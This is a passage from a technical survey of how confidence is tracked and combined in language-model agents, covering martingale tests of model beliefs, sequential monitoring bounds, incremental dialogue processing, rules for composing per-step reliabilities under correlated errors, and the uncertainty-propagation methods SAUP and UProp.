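$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(c_{t+1}-c_t)^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[c_t(1-c_t)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[c_{t+1}(1-c_{t+1})\bigr]$$

In the example, confidence moves by 0.2 in every response, a squared change of 0.04, and uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.24 to 0.20. If the squared changes in a confidence display add up to more than the fall in uncertainty, the displayed confidence changes too much.

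*Ville's inequality* limits false alarms when software checks a stream after every token. Let $M_t$ be the probability of the scores so far if the response is wrong, divided by their probability if it is right. Among right responses, the chance that $M_t$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) explains that this bound holds however often the software checks. For $\alpha = 0.05$ the threshold is 20, which corresponds to a confidence of about 0.07 in the example. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, a method by Sadhuka and colleagues that applies the inequality to partial responses. In practice, developers have to estimate the ratio from past responses, so the bound holds only with high probability.

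### Tests on language models

Several groups have tested whether the beliefs that language models express form martingales. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, gave models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 a series of data points and had them generate more. The generated points contain no new information, so on average they shouldn't change the model's predictions. The predictions stayed stable on average over short sequences but drifted over longer ones.

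Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, found a different pattern with multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. As they point out, a steady average is necessary for a martingale but not sufficient.

Reasoning seems to push models towards what they already believe. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had six models reason about forecasts, contested opinions and reviews of academic papers, while a separate model judged from the text how strongly each one held its view. They then fitted the line

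$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = M\, b_{\text{before}} + \text{constant}.$$

For a martingale, $M$ is 0. When the models reasoned step by step, $M$ was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged about 0.10 for contested opinions, which means that beliefs of 0.3 and 0.7 move 0.04 further apart with each step. In forecasting, predictions tended to be less accurate when $M$ was further from zero.

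*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for five newer models. The models chose chemical and biological experiments and received the outcomes from existing datasets. They overreacted to the new data in every test condition, and their beliefs moved most after the first batch.

Akke and colleagues also found a flaw in the original score. If a belief is measured too high by chance, the next measurement will probably be lower, so noise alone makes $M$ negative. With a standard deviation of 0.2 for the true beliefs and 0.1 for independent measurement errors, a perfectly rational agent would score −0.2. This bias can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, which may even be too low.

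The two results may differ because the models in the first study mostly reasoned about material they already had, while those in the second kept receiving new data. If so, an agent's running confidence could change too little while it writes and too much when a tool result arrives. No one seems to have tested both effects in the same stream.

A confidence that never falls would fail such tests by design, and a trader could profit from it. If the agent traded bets at its stated confidence, the trader could buy a bet on each of the 100 responses at 0.6 and sell them all halfway through, half at 0.8 and half at 0.6, with no risk of a loss. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use guaranteed profits of this kind to measure whether a model's forecasts about different events are consistent. On events drawn from stock returns, they found substantial incoherence, and irrelevant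 details could increase it tenfold.

### Evidence for and against a response

Streamed responses can contain evidence that should lower confidence. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that, in mathematical answers, average token probabilities tend to rise in responses that end up right and fall in those that end up wrong. A rule that never lets confidence fall would discard the evidence from falling probabilities. Confidence also doesn't become more trustworthy just because there is more text. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports that average confidence from token probabilities stayed nearly constant during reasoning while its calibration error grew.

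Song, Li and Liu (2026), in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, estimate the chance of eventual success from the text so far and update it with each new observation $o_t$. Without the extra part of their method that lets a response switch between a reliable and an unreliable state, the update is Bayes' rule for odds:

$$\frac{c_t}{1-c_t} = \frac{c_{t-1}}{1-c_{t-1}} \times \frac{\Pr(o_t \mid \text{right})}{\Pr(o_t \mid \text{wrong})}$$

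In the 100-response example, 60 responses are right and 40 are wrong, so the odds that a response is right start at 1.5. Halfway through, 40 of the 60 right responses look good, as do 10 of the 40 wrong ones. Right responses are therefore 2.67 times as likely to look good as wrong ones. Multiplying the starting odds by 2.67 gives 4, so confidence in a response that looks good rises from 0.6 to 0.8. For a response that looks bad, the ratio is 0.44 and confidence falls to 0.4.

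With simple scores such as entropy as observations, the method improved the Brier score over a moving average in all nine main settings, by 0.010 to 0.182, but it ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the strongest standard baseline in only one. Evidence from the text itself, such as signs that the model was correcting or checking its work, improved ranking more, raising AUROC by up to 0.110. Song and colleagues acknowledge that successive observations cover much of the same text. Treating each one as new evidence could make the confidence move too far.

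A tracker also has to distinguish a bad step from a response that has gone wrong. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) labelled both in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. For a Llama model, 38.8% of steps introduced something false or unsupported, but the reasoning as a whole had gone wrong at 59.0% of steps. A sound step can continue from a false premise, so a score for the latest step may recover long before the response does, and the response may never recover.

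### Levels that record checks

AXON's rule makes sense if the level records which checks a response has passed, such as "complete", "matches the schema" and "agrees with a second source". A passed check stays passed, so the record should only grow. The market-data example fits this reading, because the program promotes only complete, validated data.

Such a level is not a probability, though. Suppose the halfway check moves the 50 good-looking responses to "speculate" and leaves the others at "doubt". Before the check, 60% of the responses at "doubt" were right. Afterwards, only 40% of those still at "doubt" are right, although their level hasn't changed. Recording whether a response failed the check or hasn't been checked would preserve this difference.

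The record also has to refer to text that no longer changes, so it is safer to attach the confidence level to a finished sentence or field than to the whole response. A claim about the whole response, such as "every name so far appears in the source", can be true after one sentence and false after the next.

### Adding, revoking and committing

Developers of spoken dialogue systems faced a similar problem long before language models. A system that waits for the end of every sentence reacts slowly, but one that starts earlier will sometimes have to revise its interpretation. *A General, Abstract Model of Incremental Dialogue Processing* (Schlangen and Skantze, 2009) describes such a system as a network of modules that pass each other small pieces of information, called *incremental units*.

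In their example, a speech recogniser hears the beginning of a number and outputs "four". More sound arrives, and "forty" becomes the better guess. By then, other modules may already be working with "four", so the recogniser must *revoke* it as well as send "forty".

Each unit therefore has links to the earlier units it is based on. When a module revokes a unit, every later module deletes that unit from its internal state and revokes anything it built from the unit. In the price pipeline, the converted amount would be based on the price from the search, and a sentence in the answer would be based on the converted amount. If the agent learned that the price was old, revoking the price would also remove the converted amount and the sentence.

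A unit has separate fields for confidence and *commitment*. Confidence can go up or down. Commitment is a yes-or-no promise never to revoke the unit, so it can only change from no to yes. AXON's stream model applies one rule to both, and that rule is right only for commitment.

A committed unit can still be wrong. In NUMBERS, a system for dictating numbers that Schlangen and Skantze built on this model, the recogniser commits to its words after two seconds of silence. The other modules start before then, so the system can react in about 200 milliseconds at suitable moments, compared with at least 750 in common systems that wait for a pause. *Middleware for Incremental Processing in Conversational Agents*, by Schlangen, Baumann and colleagues, describes implementations at three sites. *Incremental Processing for Neural Conversational Models* extends the approach to neural networks, so far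 only as a proof of concept.

Commercial speech recognition has a related feature. Google's Cloud Speech-to-Text, for example, can send interim results while someone is still talking, each with a *stability* score from 0 to 1. The score estimates how likely the recogniser is to keep its current guess, not how likely the guess is to be right. If a recogniser reliably mishears "fifteen" as "fifty", its wrong guess can still get a high stability score.

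Ordinary token streaming is an extreme case. The software sends each token once and never changes it, so every token is committed immediately and perfectly stable, even if the model gave it a probability of 0.4.

### Acting on a partial response

Programs can do useful work before a model finishes its response. Ax, a library for building programs around language models, streams by default for this reason. In the price pipeline, the calculator could start as soon as the price appears.

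The simplest danger is an incomplete value that looks complete. If the model is writing the price 119.00, a program that reads the stream too early can get 11. As with "four" and "forty", the partial value is valid, so checking that the price is positive wouldn't catch the error. Waiting for the character that ends the field prevents it and adds almost no delay.

Other errors come to light only after something has happened on the strength of the partial output. How much revoking still achieves then depends on what that was:

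| What has already happened | What revoking can still do |
|---|---|
| The text is in a buffer | Delete it before anyone sees it |
| The customer has read the text | Replace it and point out the change |
| The agent has sent a search request | Ignore the result |
| The agent has sent a payment | Nothing without a further action, such as a refund |

Schlangen and Skantze treat a public action, such as saying something aloud, as committing the system to the units that led to it. If one of those units turns out to be wrong, revoking it conflicts with that commitment, so the system should correct itself openly. Silently changing a price in a streamed answer would therefore be a poor solution, since the customer may already have acted on the old one.

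The order of the text also matters, because an agent that explains the shop's delivery terms first and gives the price last has more time to check the price before the customer sees it. Tool calls that change something should also wait until the values they depend on are committed, and the side-effect hints in MCP could help a program decide which calls to hold back.

Replacing text on the screen also leaves the wrong text in the model's context, where the model will continue to build on it. Dialogue systems with incremental units record which later units depend on a revoked one, but a language model has no such record, and any later token may depend on any earlier one. The closest equivalent is to cut the context at the wrong token and regenerate from there. If the customer has already read the discarded part, the new text has to correct it, and the model's input has to include what is being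 corrected.

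## Combining confidence across steps

Links between incremental units show which parts of an answer must be removed if a price turns out to be wrong, but not how likely the price is to be wrong. A program that reports a single confidence score for the final answer has to calculate it from the confidences of the steps behind it, and the common rules for doing so can give very different results.

### The product, the lowest value and the range

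Suppose the search result in the price pipeline is right with probability 0.80, the agent reads the price correctly with probability 0.95, and the calculation is right with probability 0.99. Ignoring the small chance that two errors cancel out, the converted price is right only if all three steps are.

One rule is to multiply, which gives $0.80 \times 0.95 \times 0.99 \approx 0.75$. Another is to take the lowest value, 0.80, as AXON does with its trust levels. A more cautious approach makes no assumption about how the errors are related and gives a range. For $m$ steps with success probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_m$, the *Fréchet inequalities* are

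$$\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_{i} p_i - (m-1)\Bigr) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{all steps right}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i.$$

The upper limit holds because a chain can't be right more often than its weakest step. The lower limit comes from adding up the failures. In 100 runs, the pipeline makes 20 bad searches, 5 misreadings and 1 miscalculation, so at most 26 runs can go wrong and at least 74 must be right. *On Selecting a Conjunction Operation in Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2016) explains that these inequalities are the only limits. Every value between them is correct for some pattern of errors.

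| Rule | Price pipeline | 20 steps at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Lowest value | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Range under any dependence | 0.74 to 0.80 | 0 to 0.95 |

The lowest value is right if all the misreadings and miscalculations happen in runs where the search already failed. The bottom of the range is right if no run has more than one error. The product is right if the errors are independent, so that the agent misreads 5% of the good pages and 5% of the bad ones.

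The choice of rule hardly matters for the pipeline but matters a great deal for the longer chain. The lowest step confidence can overstate the confidence of the whole sequence by at most the sum of the other steps' failure probabilities, which is 0.06 in the pipeline and 0.95 in the 20-step chain. Using it is therefore reasonable when one weak step causes most of the failures, but misleading when many steps each carry a small risk. It would also give a 200-step chain the same confidence of 0.95 as the 20-step chain, and it wouldn't change if a developer improved every step except the weakest.

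The range has the opposite weakness. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) point out in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that its lower limit is zero whenever the average reliability of the $m$ steps is at or below $1 - 1/m$, which is 0.95 for 20 steps.

If a developer has run the whole pipeline many times and knows the outcomes, counting the successes is simpler than any of these rules. For cases with data only on how often some of the steps succeed together, Bhardwaj and colleagues search all error patterns consistent with those data for the least favourable one. On a four-stage pipeline, this gave a guaranteed minimum success rate of 0.25 using data on single stages and pairs, and 0.41 once they added groups of three.

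They advise against filling the gap with a standard statistical model of dependence. Suppose three components are each right 60% of the time, and any two are right together 46.5% of the time. The rate at which all three are right could then be anywhere from 33.0% to 46.5%, but a common model gives a single figure, 39.2%. If the true rate is 33.0%, more data narrows the confidence interval around 39.2% until its lower limit is above the true rate.

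### Agreement between sources

These rules apply to answers that need every step to be right. Combining confidence from two sources that support the same answer requires a different calculation, because their agreement is evidence for that answer.

Suppose the agent asks two independent sources whether a shop still sells a product. Each is right 80% of the time, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. Before the sources answer, the probability that both will be right is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, and the probability that both will be wrong is $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$. If both say yes, they must be either both right or both wrong, so the answer is right with probability $0.64/0.68 \approx 0.94$. Taking the lowest confidence would give only 0.80, and taking the product would give 0.64, which is the probability that both sources are right before their answers are known.

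In terms of odds, as Lin and colleagues set out for votes among agents, each independent source multiplies the odds by a factor of its own:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{true} \mid v_1,\dots,v_m)}{\Pr(\text{false} \mid v_1,\dots,v_m)} = \frac{\Pr(\text{true})}{\Pr(\text{false})} \times \prod_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\Pr(v_j \mid \text{true})}{\Pr(v_j \mid \text{false})}$$

Here $v_j$ is the answer from source $j$. A yes from a source that is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds by 4 and a no divides them by 4, so one of each leaves the agent where it started. Nine such sources that split five to four change the odds only as much as a single source would. Two yeses raise a starting probability of 0.5 to 0.94, but if only 10% of such products were still on sale, they would raise the probability only to 0.64.

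All this depends on independence. If the second source copies the first, its yes adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.80. With a correlation of $\rho$ between the two sources' errors, the probability after two yeses is

$$\frac{0.64 + 0.16\rho}{0.68 + 0.32\rho}.$$

| Two sources that agree | Probability that they are right |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.94 |
| Correlation of 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Correlation of 0.92 | 0.81 |
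| The second copies the first | 0.80 |

The 0.25 is the average that Gorbett and colleagues found between different models. The 0.92 comes from an experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, in which one agent handed its work to another and a program scored both. When both agents ran the same model, they both failed 90.0% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Some of these shared failures may come from the handoff, since the second agent built on the first one's work. But the shared model clearly contributed, because the association fell significantly when the second agent ran a different model. It did not fall significantly further when that model came from another company.

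Asking the same model again may therefore add very little reliability. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes voting among repeated calls to a model, and its basic error model treats calls with different random seeds as independent. Its analysis also considers a weaker assumption. The basic assumption is doubtful because a new seed changes which tokens the software picks but not the model's knowledge. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that agents in the same-model condition succeeded on about 61% of tasks. Two independent agents with that success rate would both fail on 15% of tasks, whereas a correlation of 0.92 between their outcomes implies that both would fail on 37%.

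Unlike a yes-or-no question, a question about a price has many possible wrong answers. If ten wrong prices were equally likely, two independent sources would rarely give the same one, so their agreement would raise the probability that the price is correct above 0.99. But many pages may show the same wrong price, such as last year's, and two pages that do so are not independent in the sense the formula requires.

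### Why calibrated steps don't make a calibrated run

Even if the confidence for every step is calibrated, multiplying the confidences may not give a calibrated figure for the whole run. Lin and colleagues show this with a coin example.

If an agent's two steps depend on the same fair coin flip, and both succeed on heads and fail on tails, then each step succeeds half the time and a constant *step confidence* of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. The product of the two confidences is 0.25, but the run succeeds half the time. If instead the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the step confidences are still calibrated and their product is still 0.25, but the run never succeeds.

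The step confidences leave out how the steps are related. For two steps with success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between their outcomes,

$$\Pr(\text{both right}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The coin examples have $\rho = 1$ and $\rho = -1$. For the search and the reading in the pipeline, the formula gives $0.76 + 0.087\rho$. With these success rates, $\rho$ can only lie between about −0.11 and 0.46, which also explains why the pipeline's range is so narrow. With more than two steps, pairwise correlations no longer determine the probability that all the steps succeed, as the three-component example showed.

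Multiplication is still correct if one multiplies the right probabilities. Let $Y_t$ be 1 if step $t$ succeeds. The chain rule of probability gives the *trajectory reliability* $R$, the probability that the whole run reaches its goal, as

$$R = \prod_{t=1}^{T} q_t, \qquad q_t = \Pr(Y_t = 1 \mid Y_1 = \dots = Y_{t-1} = 1).$$

Each $q_t$ is the success rate of a step among runs in which everything has gone right so far. The product of these rates is exact for any kind of dependence between steps. In the first coin example the rates are 0.5 and 1, and in the second they are 0.5 and 0. For the pipeline, 0.75 is exactly right if the agent correctly reads 95% of the pages *that have the right price* and the calculator is right in 99% of the cases where every earlier step was right. If the 95% is the rate over all pages, including old ones, the product is only an approximation.

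The drawback is that fewer runs are left to measure at each step. In a 20-step chain with $q_t = 0.95$, only 38% of runs reach the last step without an error.

Lin and colleagues also limit how far the simple product of overall success rates can be from the truth:

$$\Bigl|R - \prod_{t} p_t\Bigr| \le \sum_{k=2}^{T} |q_k - p_k|, \qquad q_k - p_k = \rho_k \sqrt{\frac{(1-R_{k-1})\,p_k(1-p_k)}{R_{k-1}}}$$

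$R_{k-1}$ is the probability that the first $k-1$ steps are all right, and $\rho_k$ is the correlation between step $k$ being right and all earlier steps being right. If both correlations in the price pipeline were 0.1, the true reliability would be 0.765, and the bound would correctly place it within 0.016 of the product. Over long runs the bound soon becomes useless, because the fraction under the root grows as error-free runs become rare. With 20 steps at 0.9, a constant correlation of about 0.13 pushes the bound above 1, where it tells us nothing because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

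### Which way dependence pushes the result

Positive correlation between errors makes the product of the success rates too low an estimate for a chain, because errors tend to occur in the same runs and leave more runs without any. For example, the same-model agents each succeed on 61% of tasks, which gives a product of 37%. But their correlation of 0.92, which makes a second opinion nearly worthless, implies that both succeed on 59% of tasks. The lowest success rate, 61%, would be a better estimate here.

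*Beyond pass@1* (2026) claims the opposite, that positively correlated errors push success below the product. Its derivation correctly shows that correlation increases the variance of the number of failed steps. It then treats the larger variance as a lower chance of no failures, which doesn't follow. For the first coin example, its formula gives an upper limit of 0.29 on the success rate, but the actual rate is 0.5.

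Multiplying the average step accuracy across a run can underestimate the chance that every step is correct, even though errors do seem to cause further errors. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that models made a mistake in 3.1% of reasoning steps after a correct step and in 8.9% after a wrong one. If these rates applied throughout a run, the average step would be right 96.7% of the time, and multiplying would give a 0.51 chance of 20 correct steps. The true chance would be slightly higher, 0.53. The higher error rate lowers the average but barely affects the true chance, because it applies only to runs that already contain a mistake.

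It matters much more after a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on this from other studies. In one, 90.5% of a coding agent's edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after a failed edit. In another, a tool call that departed from the expected sequence raised the chance of the next call doing so by 22.7 percentage points. Wang and colleagues warn that much of this evidence is observational, so a hard task may have caused both the first error and the next.

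### Errors in the confidences themselves

A running product of stated confidences can also be wrong for a reason unrelated to dependence. Let $c_t$ be the stated confidence at step $t$ and $p_t$ the step's overall success rate. Lin and colleagues split the total error into two parts:

$$\prod_t c_t - R = \Bigl(\prod_t c_t - \prod_t p_t\Bigr) - \Bigl(R - \prod_t p_t\Bigr)$$

The first bracket compares the stated confidences with the success rates, and the second measures the effect of dependence. With positive correlation the second bracket is positive, which lowers the total. So if a product of confidences is far too high, positive dependence can't be the reason, and the likely cause is the confidences themselves. Small exaggerations compound quickly. If an agent claims 0.99 for each of 20 steps but is right 95% of the time, the product of its confidences is 0.82, while the product of its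 success rates is 0.36.

However, the first bracket isn't always a fault. In the first example, an estimator given the coin's result would output a confidence of 1 for both steps or 0 for both. These confidences would be calibrated, and their product would match the outcome every time. Better information at each step can therefore remove an error that calibration alone does not.

To measure both parts, Lin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B chains of four unrelated questions, either all in one conversation or each in a separate conversation. A chain counted as a success only if all four answers were right. The questions were school mathematics problems from GSM8K or trivia from TriviaQA, with 150 chains in each condition.

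| Questions | Conversation | Single answers right | Product | Chains fully right | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Shared | 78.2% | 37% | 42.0% | 0.089 |
| GSM8K | Separate | 79.2% | 39% | 38.0% | 0.000 |
| TriviaQA | Shared | 74.0% | 30% | 29.3% | 0.001 |
| TriviaQA | Separate | 73.0% | 28% | 28.7% | 0.019 |

Multiplying the true success rates gave a figure close to the real result in every condition. The model's stated confidences were much too high, at 0.90 to 0.98 per answer, so their products averaged 0.65 to 0.91, two to three times the share of chains that were fully right. For the mathematics chains in a shared conversation, overconfidence added 0.468 to the gap between the estimate and the real result, while dependence between answers reduced it by 0.048, so efforts to improve that estimate should start with the confidences.

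The single positive correlation is weak evidence of dependence. Its 95% interval runs from 0.023 to 0.159, and it comes from one of four tests, with no correction for multiple testing. The experiment also used no tools, and no answer depended on an earlier one. This removes most of what connects the steps of a real agent, so the correlations should be lower than in ordinary use.

### Steps that the agent repairs

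The formulas for $R$ assume that a run succeeds exactly when every step does, which rules out recovery from a failed step. Many agents do recover, for example by repeating a search that timed out, or by looking again after noticing that a price is in the wrong currency.

Wang and colleagues use a small model with invented numbers to show how much repairing errors matters. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently lost. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run is lost with probability 0.05. Without repair, about 5% of runs are clean after 100 steps, which equals 0.97^100. If the agent repairs a contaminated run with probability 0.25 at each step, about 58% are clean after 100 steps. Multiplying the per-step probabilities of avoiding an error gives about 5% in both cases, because it doesn't account for repair.

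Lin and colleagues describe a solution, which is to redefine a successful step as one after which the run can still reach its goal. By definition, a run then succeeds exactly when all its steps do. If the search in the pipeline returns last year's price, that step still counts as a success as long as the agent could check another page. The failure occurs at the step where the customer gets the wrong price and there is no further chance to correct it.

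Under this definition, nobody can observe success during the run, because it depends on what could still happen. Estimating it is essentially the same problem as estimating the reliability of the whole run.

The new definition removes the composition problem, as Lin and colleagues write, but only if one multiplies the conditional probabilities $q_t$. Suppose a good outcome is still possible after the first step in 90% of runs, after the second in 80%, and after the third and last in 70%. Runs then succeed 70% of the time. The product of the three overall rates is 0.50, which is too low. The conditional rates are $0.9$, $0.8/0.9$ and $0.7/0.8$, and their product is 0.70. The lowest overall rate is also 0.70. Once a run can no longer succeed, no later step can count as successful, so the overall rates can only fall, and the last one is the run's success rate. Taking the lowest value is therefore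 exact for steps defined this way, although it is a poor rule for ordinary steps.

### Hard tasks and long tasks

Steps can be correlated without influencing each other. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with every step right 99% of the time, and half are hard, with every step right 90% of the time. Within each task, the steps are independent. The average step is right 94.5% of the time, and multiplying that average over 20 steps would give a success rate of 32%. The actual rate is 47%, because pooling easy and hard tasks creates a positive correlation between steps.

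The same effect makes it difficult to learn about individual steps from overall success rates. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that an agent might have a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a human. By the product rule, the success rate would then halve each time the task length grew by a fixed number of minutes. Later analyses found that success falls more slowly on long tasks, and Ord concluded in 2026 that the chance of failing in each minute probably declines as a task goes on.

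Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such curves can't support that conclusion. In the example with easy and hard tasks, 63% of runs get through the first ten steps without an error, and 75% of those get through the next ten. The second figure is higher because hard tasks have dropped out, not because the agent has become more reliable. Under the assumptions of Zhao's model, such a curve is compatible with a failure rate that stays constant, falls or rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these cases, but only if the early steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one.

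Zhao tested that condition and found that it did not hold. Qwen3-8B worked through chains of simple calculations in short and long versions that shared the same first 24 steps. It got all 24 right in 87% of runs when the chain ended there, but in only 72% when the chain continued to 48. For gpt-oss-20b, doubling the length from 48 to 96 steps cut the share of runs with the first 48 steps correct by 31.5 percentage points. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Step success rates measured in short tests can therefore be too high for long runs, and multiplying them can overestimate the chance that a whole run succeeds, even when positive dependence between steps would otherwise make the product too low.

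### Dependence in a household simulation

The best measurement of dependence in a working agent comes from ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent has to find and move objects. Lin and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B through 512 attempts of up to 50 steps each at 134 games, and analysed 416 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B. A planner built into the simulation calculates how far the agent is from its goal, so every step has an exact label. Each model attempted most games several times, so the researchers could hold difficulty constant by comparing attempts at the same game.

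The table shows the correlation, within the same game, between success at a step and a clean record before it. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

| What counts as a successful step | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't take the agent further from the goal | 0.035 (0.002 to 0.067) | 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.047) |
| The simulation allows the action | 0.178 (0.123 to 0.236) | 0.267 (0.202 to 0.329) |
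| It brings the agent closer to the goal | 0.395 (0.304 to 0.478) | 0.265 (0.119 to 0.404) |

The steps depend on each other, but the strength of the dependence varies with the definition of success. The lenient definition in the first row is not very informative for Llama, since 96% of its steps satisfied it. Differences in difficulty also affect the coefficients. Without the restriction to the same game, Qwen's coefficient in the first row would be 0.079 instead of 0.035.

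Even with the lenient definition, the product was clearly too low over long runs. For Qwen, the product gave a 0.49 chance of 20 successful steps in a row, while the real figure was 0.62. At 50 steps, the product was 0.14 and the real figure was 0.27. The bound held in both cases, but at 50 steps it allowed an error of up to 0.76, which was too large for the bound to be much use.

These results come from one simulation and two fairly small models, and they depend on the planner's definition of progress. The Llama results also leave out 3 of 16 batches, which the researchers abandoned because the planner took too long.

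Avoiding wrong steps was also not the same as succeeding. In 201 of Qwen's attempts, at least one step took the agent further from the goal. The agent recovered in 60% of these attempts, in that the planner's remaining route returned to its earlier length. Yet only 10% of the 201 succeeded, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the steps spent on recovering. Their figures also imply that about 68 of the other 311 attempts failed without a step in the wrong direction, which can happen when an agent makes too little progress before its steps run out. Even a perfect estimate of the chance that no step goes wrong would therefore have been a poor estimate of whether the agent would finish the task.

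## Methods that carry confidence through a run

An agent can fail even when no single step is wrong, and it can recover from a wrong step, so several research groups try to estimate whether the whole run will succeed. Some of their methods produce a probability. Others produce an *uncertainty score*, which should be higher for runs that are more likely to fail but needs calibrating before it can be used as a probability.

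### Weighting steps by their importance

SAUP (Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation), a method from 2024, adds up the uncertainty of the steps but gives some steps more weight than others. Lin and colleagues summarise it as

$$\hat U(\tau) = \sum_t w_t u_t, \qquad w_t = g(s_t, h_{t-1}),$$

where $u_t$ is the uncertainty at step $t$, and a trained function $g$ sets the weight from the current state $s_t$ and the history $h_{t-1}$. In the price pipeline, doubt about which product the customer means matters more than doubt about how to word the reply. Suppose these steps have weights of 0.9 and 0.1. A run with an uncertainty of 0.5 about the product and none about the wording scores 0.45, while a run with the reverse pattern scores 0.05. A plain average would give both runs 0.25.

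Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025) write in *UProp* that SAUP predicts the weights with a hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved state from a sequence of observations. They object that training this model requires correct answers from the kind of task it will be used on, so a developer with a new pipeline would have to label past runs first. The score can also rise just because a run has more steps, so it may partly measure length.

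### Uncertainty inherited from earlier decisions

Duan and colleagues divide the uncertainty at each step into a part that arises there and a part that comes from earlier decisions. Write $x$ for the task and $y_t$ for the decision at step $t$, with $H$ for entropy and $I$ for mutual information as before. Then

$$H(y_t \mid x) = \underbrace{H(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, x)}_{\text{arises at step } t} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} I(y_t; y_i \mid y_{i+1:t-1}, x)}_{\text{inherited}}.$$

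Suppose the agent is equally likely to search a European shop or an American one, and then always converts from euros if the shop was European and from dollars if it was American. The choice of currency has one bit of uncertainty, all of it inherited from the choice of shop, because the shop determines the currency. A method that examined only the second step of a single run would find no uncertainty. If the agent instead picked the currency at random regardless of the shop, the whole bit would arise at the second step.

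Calculating the inherited part exactly would mean exploring every combination of earlier decisions, and their number grows exponentially. UProp samples instead:

1. The model proposes $N$ decisions for the current step.
2. The software picks one of them at random, carries it out and moves to the next step.
3. When the run ends, the software starts again, until it has $Z$ runs.

The estimate of what step $t$ inherits from the step before it is

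$$-\log \sum_{n=1}^{N} K_N\bigl(d(y_{t-1}^{(n)}, y_{t-1}^{(k)})\bigr).$$

$y_{t-1}^{(k)}$ is the decision that the agent carried out, $d$ is the difference in wording between that decision and each proposal, and $K_N$ is a bell-shaped function that shrinks as the difference grows. The estimate is therefore higher when the proposals differ more from the decision carried out.

This is a rough substitute for mutual information, because $y_t$ does not appear in it. In the example, the true value is one bit if the currency depends on the shop and zero if it doesn't, but the estimate is the same in both cases. The random currency is also a counterexample to the paper's theorem that the estimate converges to the true value.

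To stop long runs from scoring higher merely because of their length, Duan and colleagues divide each run's total by a further factor. With $a_t$ for the uncertainty that arises at step $t$ and $b_t$ for the inherited part, the score of a run is

$$\frac{\sum_t (a_t + b_t)}{\sum_t (1 + b_t/a_t)} = \frac{\sum_t w_t a_t}{\sum_t w_t}, \qquad w_t = 1 + \frac{b_t}{a_t}.$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the steps' own uncertainties, so UProp is closer to SAUP than it first appears. The weights come from sampling instead of training, and they are high for steps whose inherited uncertainty is large compared with their own. If $a_t$ is the same at every step, the inherited part cancels out.

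The researchers tested UProp with five models, including GPT-4.1-Nano and DeepSeek-V3. AgentBench-OS has tasks on a Linux computer, such as finding a particular file. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several facts, which the agents looked up on Wikipedia. The table shows the AUROC for predicting success, averaged over the models.

| Method | AgentBench-OS | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
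| Entropy, averaged over steps | 0.748 | 0.593 |
| Semantic entropy, averaged over steps | 0.738 | 0.574 |
| UProp | 0.771 | 0.628 |

UProp had the highest score for four of the five models on each benchmark. UProp and average entropy use the same entropy for the uncertainty that arises at each step, so UProp's lead (0.023 and 0.035) is a reasonable measure of how much it helps to include uncertainty inherited from earlier steps. Duan and colleagues report a larger effect on AgentBench-OS, where removing the inherited uncertainty lowered AUROC by 0.044 to 0.067. But UProp without it did worse than average entropy for four of the five models, so this comparison probably overstates the benefit. On StrategyQA, UProp's AUROC for GPT-4.1-Nano was 0.544, barely better than chance.

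Inherited uncertainty was also found to dominate the later steps of a run. The formula partly guarantees this result because it adds one term for every earlier step.

By default, UProp uses ten runs with ten proposals per step, so it needs about 100 generations per step, and the agent has to make all its tool calls ten times. Lin and colleagues point out that repeating a run may be impossible if it sends a message or deletes a file. The method also assumes that the same decisions always lead to the same tool results, and its score doesn't rise if all ten runs receive the same wrong price.

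### Learning from the whole trajectory

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, avoid repeated runs by learning from past ones. Their method takes the log-probability of every token the agent produced and computes 48 features of the run, in four groups:

| Group | What the features describe |
|---|---|
| Dynamics | How confidence changes from step to step |
| Stability | How much token probabilities vary within a step |
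| Position | Confidence at the first and last steps |
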